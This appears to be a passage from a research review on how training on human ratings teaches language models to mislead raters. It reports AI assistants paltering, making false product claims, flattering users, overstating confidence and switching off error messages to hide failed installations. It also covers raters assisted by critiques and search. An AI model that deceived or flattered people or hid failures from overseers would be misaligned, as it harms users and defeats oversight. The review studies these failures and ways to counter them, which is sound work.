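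The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. To measure this indifference, the researchers asked the assistant a multiple-choice question about each feature and took the probability it gave as its belief. Then they compared beliefs with claims:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An honest model scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. A model that makes the same claim whatever it believes scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the products. It had become less committed to reporting what it knew. The conclusion depends on how well a multiple-choice probability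 captures a belief, but the rise in false claims does not, since the researchers knew what was in the table.

After training, the assistant also did more paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. The study scored customers' outcomes from −1, for a purchase that lacked what they needed, to 1. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points before training and 0.89 afterwards, more than any other tactic in the study. A grader that only checks whether statements are true would miss paltering. However, another model labelled the tactics, and people who labelled a sample agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so the counts of particular tactics are less reliable than the counts of false claims.

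*RLHS* tested one of these shopping assistants with real people. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants and assigned half of them to an assistant trained on immediate ratings. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 before they learned how their purchases had turned out, and 2.65 after. Those who bought something regretted it 64% of the time. Their average outcome was −0.16, and buying nothing would have given them 0. The study shows that people can be pleased with an assistant that serves them badly. It doesn't show how much of the bad service came from RLHF, because the other half of the participants used an assistant trained differently and nobody used the untrained model.

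### How large is the effect in ordinary training?

The parties to this dispute agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead their raters. Chandna and colleagues consider this clear in theory, and separate theoretical work derives it formally for raters who see only part of what a model did. The incentive also appears when persuasion is the stated goal. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces reward hacking to rewarding a model for changing someone's belief without specifying how.

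The experiments also show that models act on the incentive when the grader can't check the relevant facts. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not unique to Llama. In all these experiments, the grader had a gap that the researchers either built in or, in the reading task, left there through the code. The results therefore give little evidence of how often such gaps occur in the rating work that companies pay for.

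The best-known production case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. Its training involved feedback from users, which makes it closer to the booking assistant than to the reading task. A model can infer from a user's messages what that user would like to hear. It usually has little information about a paid rater, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues therefore expect paid raters to be harder to exploit, though these raters, like users, don't see everything.

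There is little evidence that training on paid raters' judgements makes finished models much more likely to mislead raters. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared how often six public models, some with preference training and some without, responded to harmful requests with help that looked real but was deliberately useless. The models with preference training did this slightly less often, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and deceiving someone who makes a harmful request differs from deceiving a rater to gain approval.

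*Machine Bullshit* suggests that the effect is weaker on tasks unlike the one used in training. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping task, by 7.9% in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% on political questions. A company that trains on a wide mixture of tasks, many of which raters can check, may see increases closer to the smaller figures. But the effect could also be larger, because companies optimise harder than these researchers did and their models are far better at constructing arguments than a 7-billion-parameter Llama.

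How easily raters are misled also depends heavily on whether they ever learn that they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had people consult assistants that argued for either true or false answers. In the first conversation, with no feedback on results, the true side persuaded 65% of participants and the false side 59%, a difference too small to detect. The gap grew over further conversations, and by the end the true side persuaded everyone. When the advice came as short written hints, feedback cut reliance on wrong hints from 29% to 4% and hardly changed reliance on right ones. No model was learning from these people's verdicts, so the study can't show what happens when the assistant also adapts. It does suggest that raters are about as easy to mislead as they can be when they see an answer once, for three minutes, and never hear the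 outcome.

None of these studies ran a test that used a model from a real production pipeline, gave it the full documents, and compared how often the company's own raters approved its wrong answers before and after RLHF, with experts determining which answers were wrong.

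## Why do ratings favour agreement and unearned confidence?

Agreeing with the user takes less skill than inventing convincing evidence, because the user's message often contains the opinion that the reply needs to repeat. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses a view because the user holds it, even when the view is false. Sounding confident is just as easy, since a model can drop "I'm not sure" from any answer, right or wrong. A model can do both on a huge range of questions, so even a slight bias toward them among raters could have a large effect.

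### Agreement in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

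"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether ratings encourage agreement with the user, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Anthropic's human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen, all else equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

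Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy increasingly praised arguments that the user liked and went along with users who credited a poem to the wrong poet. When the researchers placed a request for truthful replies before each conversation being scored, the preference model selected less sycophantic answers, so its ordinary scores did not make full use of its ability to assess truthfulness.

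The researchers also wrote replies to 266 misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects polish, because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they had no pride at stake in somebody else's mistake.

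Counting agreement alone can exaggerate the problem, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, across three sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The table shows the share of pairs in which raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

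| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In the Anthropic data, raters favoured agreement more strongly when a factual claim was true than when a moral claim was unfounded, which is roughly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena, whose raters are ordinary users of a public website, shows the opposite, so human feedback does not favour flattery in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even sound comparisons carry a risk, because a reward model trained on many examples that reward agreement with true claims may learn that agreement itself is good.

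### From a rater's choice to a learned reward

Shapira and colleagues work out when that happens. Comparing two agreeing answers shows which of them is better, but it doesn't show whether agreement beats correction. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can show that. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The measure of bias is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

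If raters' choices fit the reward model's formula exactly, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement when B is positive and for correction when B is negative.

B can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet B is about −0.09 because the absurd reply loses by so much. The learned reward therefore slightly favours correction on average. This advantage disappears almost at once in training, because the policy learns to avoid the absurd reply and the remaining agreeing replies all outscore the correction. By the covariance rule described earlier, agreement starts to grow once the strength of optimisation, s, passes about 0.1.

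A real reward model predicts raters' choices imperfectly, so it may not learn a small bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still gets a higher reward if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a bias equivalent to raters choosing agreement 56% of the time is enough.

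In the experiments described earlier, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one, and about equally often across different reward model designs. The researchers also found that a model agreed with mistaken users more often after reinforcement learning than before. Optimisation increases agreement on some questions and reduces it on others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found both increases and decreases in agreement.

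Raters may have this bias because they choose the reply that seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake and choose the reply that matches their own belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. The high Chatbot Arena figure for unfounded moral claims is consistent with this, since visitors there rate replies to their own messages, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm the conjecture.

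Replacing people with a judge model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead a judge model to reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model on scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it. Values chosen at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

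### How much was there before preference training?

Ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy if a model is already sycophantic when raters first see its answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. They measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, shared users' opinions and validated people who asked for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after training on example replies was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

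The 92% figure understates the contribution of preferences. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%, so only the score above 50% reflects sycophancy. The model Tülu 3 scored 72% before any post-training, 85% after imitation training and 92% after preference training. Preference training therefore supplied about a third of the 20-point increase.

The three models also learned preferences from fixed pairs of answers, without reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the study doesn't test training that reinforces whichever of a model's own answers score well. Many of the replies they imitated came from other language models that had already been through preference training, so some of the raters' bias may have come from those replies. Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

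Still, their result suggests that neutral ratings would not be enough. A grader that scores agreement and correction equally leaves in place whatever sycophancy the model started with, so the grader has to score correction higher to remove it. Avoiding human ratings does not guarantee safety either. The largest late increase in opinion sharing, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came during a final stage of training on verifiable rewards.

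### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update mentioned earlier on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it from ChatGPT three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

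A small change in how reward signals are weighted can determine whether the policy learns to flatter, even if each signal scores every answer as before. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and users' thumbs-up ratings add 3. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for the ratings, flattery loses 0.2 points overall, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it gains 0.2.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it shared the bias of the new training signal and was unlikely to expose it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users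 liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

The account does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It describes no version trained without that signal but otherwise unchanged, and OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

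### Why asking users does not help

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that replacing thumbs ratings with a more careful survey about quality and trust would work. The researchers first compared 11 models with people on questions about personal conduct, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of internet forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

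Then they ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares participants who got the endorsing version with those who got the critical one.

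| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −21% to −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% to +15% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the endorsing version more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement. Participants often described the endorsing replies as objective or honest, so asking them to reward honesty might well have produced the same ratings.

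However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot. According to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live conversations was told to treat the user's actions as morally acceptable and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of being condemned. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live conversations either, so a participant who declined to apologise was not necessarily making a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The endorsing reply got the better rating in those disputes, and a reward model trained on such ratings would reward it.

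Newer models are sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues included GPT-5 in their tests, which ran between March and August 2025. The following year, Bhattacharjee and colleagues evaluated 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A better grader in training would not remove the profile, but it could reward the model for not being swayed by it.

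### Why confidence pays

A rater who can't check a claim has to judge by other signs, and tone is one of the easiest to read. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false.

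Separate raters' scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. That correlation overstates how much tone alone raises scores. Good answers may sound more assertive, and the cautious instruction also made models refuse far more often (24% of the time, up from 3.5%), which raters mark down heavily. The count of missed errors is stronger evidence, because Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from it.

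*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters in the public comparison data behind one reward model were biased against doubt but did not favour emphasis. They chose plain statements slightly more often than statements with phrases such as "I'm certain", and they chose hedged statements least. The reward model had learned the same order. Given a question about a capital city and only the opening words of a reply, it gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. Those openings contained no answer, so correctness cannot explain the scores.

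The reward model also seems to have exaggerated the bias. In the raters' data, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Under the standard formula, a reward gap of 5.89 predicts raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the reward model was trained on full answers rather than sentence fragments, but it suggests how a mild dislike among raters could become a heavy penalty in training.

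Readers tend to trust an answer that expresses no doubt, even if it doesn't claim certainty. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

They then had small groups play 50 rounds of a trivia game in which an assistant stated its confidence. During the first 20 rounds, it gave one group five wrong answers with great certainty and another group five right answers with too much doubt. In the remaining 30 rounds, its stated confidence was accurate for both groups. In those rounds, players who had seen false confidence made the right choice about whether to rely on the assistant 86% of the time, compared with 98% for those who had seen false doubt. Raters penalise doubt even though unearned confidence did more lasting damage to players' decisions.

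Models can also state their confidence as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. Training with such a reward model rewards the policy for claiming high confidence every time, and readers then can't use the number to judge how likely an answer is to be right.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two corrections. One adds confidence scores to the reward model's training examples, so that the reward model learns to match stated confidence to quality. The other adjusts each reward during training according to how it compares with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy without much loss of performance. The second correction has a clear weakness in preventing deception, because it uses the reward model's own score to judge quality. If a convincing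 falsehood scores above average, the correction treats it as deserving confidence. Scoring rules that reward accurate confidence avoid this problem, but they require knowing whether the answer was right.

All of these measurements of confidence date from 2024 or earlier. Human raters' preference for confidence has probably changed little, since people still have to judge claims they can't check. Reward models may have changed a great deal, so the old figures are a poor guide to how strongly 2026 models reward confidence.

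### Subtracting the bias

If raters score agreement too highly, a developer could subtract the excess from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. They consider all policies that agree with mistaken users no more often than the starting model does, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. This preserves the other effects of training as far as possible.

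The solution lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor and then rescales. That is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty, λ, from the reward of each agreeing answer. Let W₁ be the average of the earlier weight, exp(s × r), over the starting model's agreeing answers and W₀ the average over its corrections. The penalty multiplies W₁ by exp(−s × λ). Agreement stays exactly as common as it was at the start if the two averages are then equal, which gives

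λ = (1/s) × log(W₁ / W₀)

If W₁ is already smaller than W₀, training reduces agreement without help and the penalty is zero.

When all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn the same lower reward, the penalty λ equals the difference, which is about 0.85 if raters prefer agreement 70% of the time. Otherwise, the average difference is a bad guide to λ. In the earlier example with one absurd reply in ten, the average reward slightly favoured correction, but at s = 1 the penalty still has to be about 0.30 because the policy will concentrate on the agreeing replies that score well.

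The penalty only returns sycophancy to its level before preference training. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is already present by then, the penalty would leave most of it in place. A developer could choose a larger penalty, but would lose the guarantee that the policy stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF produces.

It also requires a detector of agreement, which the policy may learn to evade. A reply can accept a false premise without saying "you're right", and training against the detector would reward replies whose agreement it misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy with best-of-n sampling.

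The formula applies the penalty only when the user is wrong, so in practice someone has to determine which users are wrong. Suppose the starting model agrees with users half the time, raters prefer agreement 70% of the time whether or not the user is right, and s is 5. Ordinary training raises agreement to nearly 99%, and the penalty brings it back to 50%. Suppose also that 900 of every 1,000 users are right, and that a classifier correctly identifies 90% of the users who are right and 90% of those who are wrong. The penalty then applies to 90 users who are wrong and 90 who are right. It prevents about 44 sycophantic answers, but also withholds agreement from about 44 users who are right.

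The penalty on agreement does less harm if raters reward agreeing with users who are right more than agreeing with users who are wrong. If raters preferred agreement 88% of the time when the user was right, a reward gap of 2, then subtracting 0.85 would still leave the policy agreeing with those users almost always. The penalty therefore does the least harm when raters can already recognise a true claim. When they can't, its value depends on a classifier that can identify which users are mistaken, and a developer with such a classifier could use it to grade the answers directly.

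## Do better-informed raters reward fewer misleading answers?

Users of the booking assistant described earlier didn't see the error message, so the assistant could report a booking that never happened. If raters could see more, or had help interpreting what they saw, they might stop rewarding such reports.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses RLHF with a rater who sees only part of what a model did. The rater reads a log, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the work by averaging the values of the possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A policy trained on those scores maximises apparent reward, which is the value of what the rater believes happened.

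In their simplest example, a software agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages during the attempt, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A rater who knew about a hidden failure would subtract a further r points for hiding it. But when CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

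Let q be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. An open failure costs the agent 5 points, while a silent log costs it only q(5 + r) on average. Hiding failures therefore pays whenever

q < 5 / (5 + r)

With r at 1, RLHF would reward hiding the messages unless the rater were more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Suppose the installation works half the time and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure. Trying with the messages on is worth 3.5 points, and the rater estimates its value correctly. Trying with the messages off is worth 3 points, but the rater estimates 4.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to switch them off. When Lang and colleagues trained small policies on a simulated rater's choices, the behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts.

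They call this failure deceptive inflation. The trained policy has a higher apparent reward than the best policy, and the rater overestimates its reward more. The second failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up true reward so that the rater underestimates its reward less. This can happen in the same example if the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater would value the resulting silence at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater can see that nothing is hidden. Making raters more suspicious can thus replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

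The two failures cover every case in which RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, as long as what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Apparent reward minus true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for a policy with higher apparent reward but lower true reward than the best policy, so the rater must overestimate its reward more, underestimate it less, or both.

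### Working backwards from what the rater believed

A developer who can't show the rater more could instead model what the rater saw and believed, and adjust the reward to account for that. Lang and colleagues give a second example where this works. An agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, worth 5 more. By default, a successful NumPy installation produces no message, so a rater who sees no message can't tell whether the installation worked or the agent skipped it.

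Suppose the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success. The log then looks worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 points. Ordinary RLHF assigns 5.5 to both a successful NumPy install and Python alone, and the agent learns to skip NumPy because an attempt might visibly fail. Comparisons involving other logs show that Python alone is worth 1, so a learning algorithm that is given the rater's 90% belief can solve for the value of success, 6. The agent then learns to install NumPy.

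The correction can fail in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether the error messages were on or off. A learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the rater's choices. It could assign a very high value to success with the messages off and a low value to success with them on, and still predict every choice correctly, which would lead it to switch the messages off.

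In general, let G list the true value of every possible course of events, and let the matrix B hold the rater's beliefs. Even unlimited comparisons can determine only the product BG, up to a constant. The correction is guaranteed to work if no other set of step-by-step rewards gives the same product. Lang and colleagues call any remaining freedom the ambiguity. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong, the correction found the best policy in three, though one of those successes was luck because ambiguity remained.

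Without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. Finding out what the rater believes is harder. Nobody has a list of what a person believes after reading a log with thousands of lines, and Lang and colleagues point out that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. For now, informing the rater is more practical than modeling the rater's beliefs.

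### More time and the source documents

Two OpenAI studies show how much people miss even with ample time and the relevant material, although neither compared different time limits. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of passages up to 3,840 tokens long, giving them the passage and no time limit. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect, readers working alone found it 27% of the time.

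In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers came from the pool that rated answers for training ChatGPT, typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, which more time alone would not fill.

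Neither study trained a policy on the reviewers' judgements. In their rerun, Chandna and colleagues did train a policy, after restoring the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose, but no people rated the remaining errors.

### Critiques written by models

In both studies, some reviewers also saw criticisms written by a language model. The idea is that a person who would not find a flaw alone may recognise it when shown it.

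Saunders and colleagues showed readers up to eight model-written critiques of each summary. With the critiques, readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, up from 27%, and took only slightly longer. Under the payoffs used earlier, the break-even detection rate is one third, which falls between these two figures. But 45% is enough only if raters wrongly flag fewer than about 17% of honest answers.

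Invented flaws are therefore as important as missed ones. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the quality of the criticisms barely changed. But with help, readers made more of them. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. These figures come from summaries that contained a flaw, so they don't measure how often an honest answer would lose reward.

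McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, on code with deliberately inserted bugs, so they could check whether a critique had found a known problem. On errors ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer bugs.

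The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater did so only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of those second raters may also have believed flaws that CriticGPT invented.

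In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find problems on which people struggled to tell right from wrong, whereas the critic got one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning has a similar imbalance, since a policy can try many answers against a grader that puts little effort into each one.

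CriticGPT also learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which gave it a fixed blind spot of the kind described earlier. Training one policy with assisted raters and another without was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They warned that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

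### Newer results on assisted review

Critique assistance relies on criticisms being easier to judge than answers. A small result in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) casts some doubt on that. Three doctoral students independently compared critiques and the answers that models had rewritten in response. Pairs of students agreed about the answers in 73.5% to 79.5% of cases, but about the critiques in only 58.5% to 63%. McAleese and colleagues had also seen contractors disagree about critiques, though they agreed more when they had a description of the actual bug, which raters don't have in ordinary work.

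Shared help can also make raters' mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is weak evidence, and the narrower spread may reflect better-informed judgement. But if all the raters rely on a critique that misses a flaw, averaging their ratings won't correct the error.

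*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgments with help from an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is not trivial.

A critic can help a model that is more capable than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from the AIME, a school mathematics contest, criticised the work of one that solved 71.7%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75%. Poor critiques reduced the benefit. The experiment measured accuracy, however, and a policy that benefits from finding its own mistakes is easier to correct than one that gains from hiding them.

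### Search evidence and routing by confidence

To judge factual claims, a rater may need a source more than an opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality raters.

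The researchers also built an AI rater that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

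However, people did better than the AI rater where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

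They then tested whether the AI rater could help people with these difficult sentences, even though it judged them less accurately than people did. Ten separate groups of raters worked either without its help or with different parts of its output. The table shows how often individual raters were right when the AI rater's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| Help shown to the rater | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
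|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than with no help |

Showing people the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it produced no significant gain overall. Jain and colleagues call this harm over-reliance, and it occurred even though the instructions warned that the verdict could be incorrect. Showing a verdict with a low confidence score also caused over-reliance, which suggests that people didn't discount doubtful verdicts enough. Only quotations with search results helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference whether the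 AI was right or wrong, and neither did two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

In training, over-reliance would cause systematic rather than random errors, because people who follow a wrong verdict all make the same mistake on the same sentence.

A further experiment took a majority vote among people who saw the quotations. The majority was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Part of that gain may come from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and they were less accurate when shown the AI rater's full output than when working alone. The best form of help therefore depends on how skilled the raters already are.

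With routing by confidence, people see only the sentences on which the AI rater is unsure, so helping them cannot correct its confident mistakes. The reported accuracies imply that the best combination still misjudged about 168 sentences, and that the AI rater was confident on roughly 125 of them. If a developer used this system as a grader, the policy would gain most from falsehoods that the AI rater confidently accepts. Sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show roughly how many such falsehoods there are. Jain and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the ratings and did not train a model on them.

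### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can't judge some advice by checking a source, because its value depends on what happens to the person who follows it. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues therefore collected ratings after the outcome was known. A simulated customer talks to the shopping assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The customer compares the two services only after seeing this result. An assistant that falsely promises 8K may make the sale, but the customer learns that the promise was false before choosing between the services.

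This study, unlike those of critiques and search evidence, trained assistants on the better-informed judgements and then tested them. Participants in the human study used either the assistant trained on immediate ratings or one trained with hindsight.

| Result with real participants | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
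| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two assistants almost equally at first, so the hindsight version served them better without losing their approval. First impressions of that version were also correlated with how well the purchase turned out, but there was no significant correlation for the other assistant.

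The improvement extended beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding invented content was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. The sycophancy scores, where lower is better, were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively. The change in sycophancy is small, but both results suggest that the model trained on hindsight ratings learned more than just to be careful about product features.

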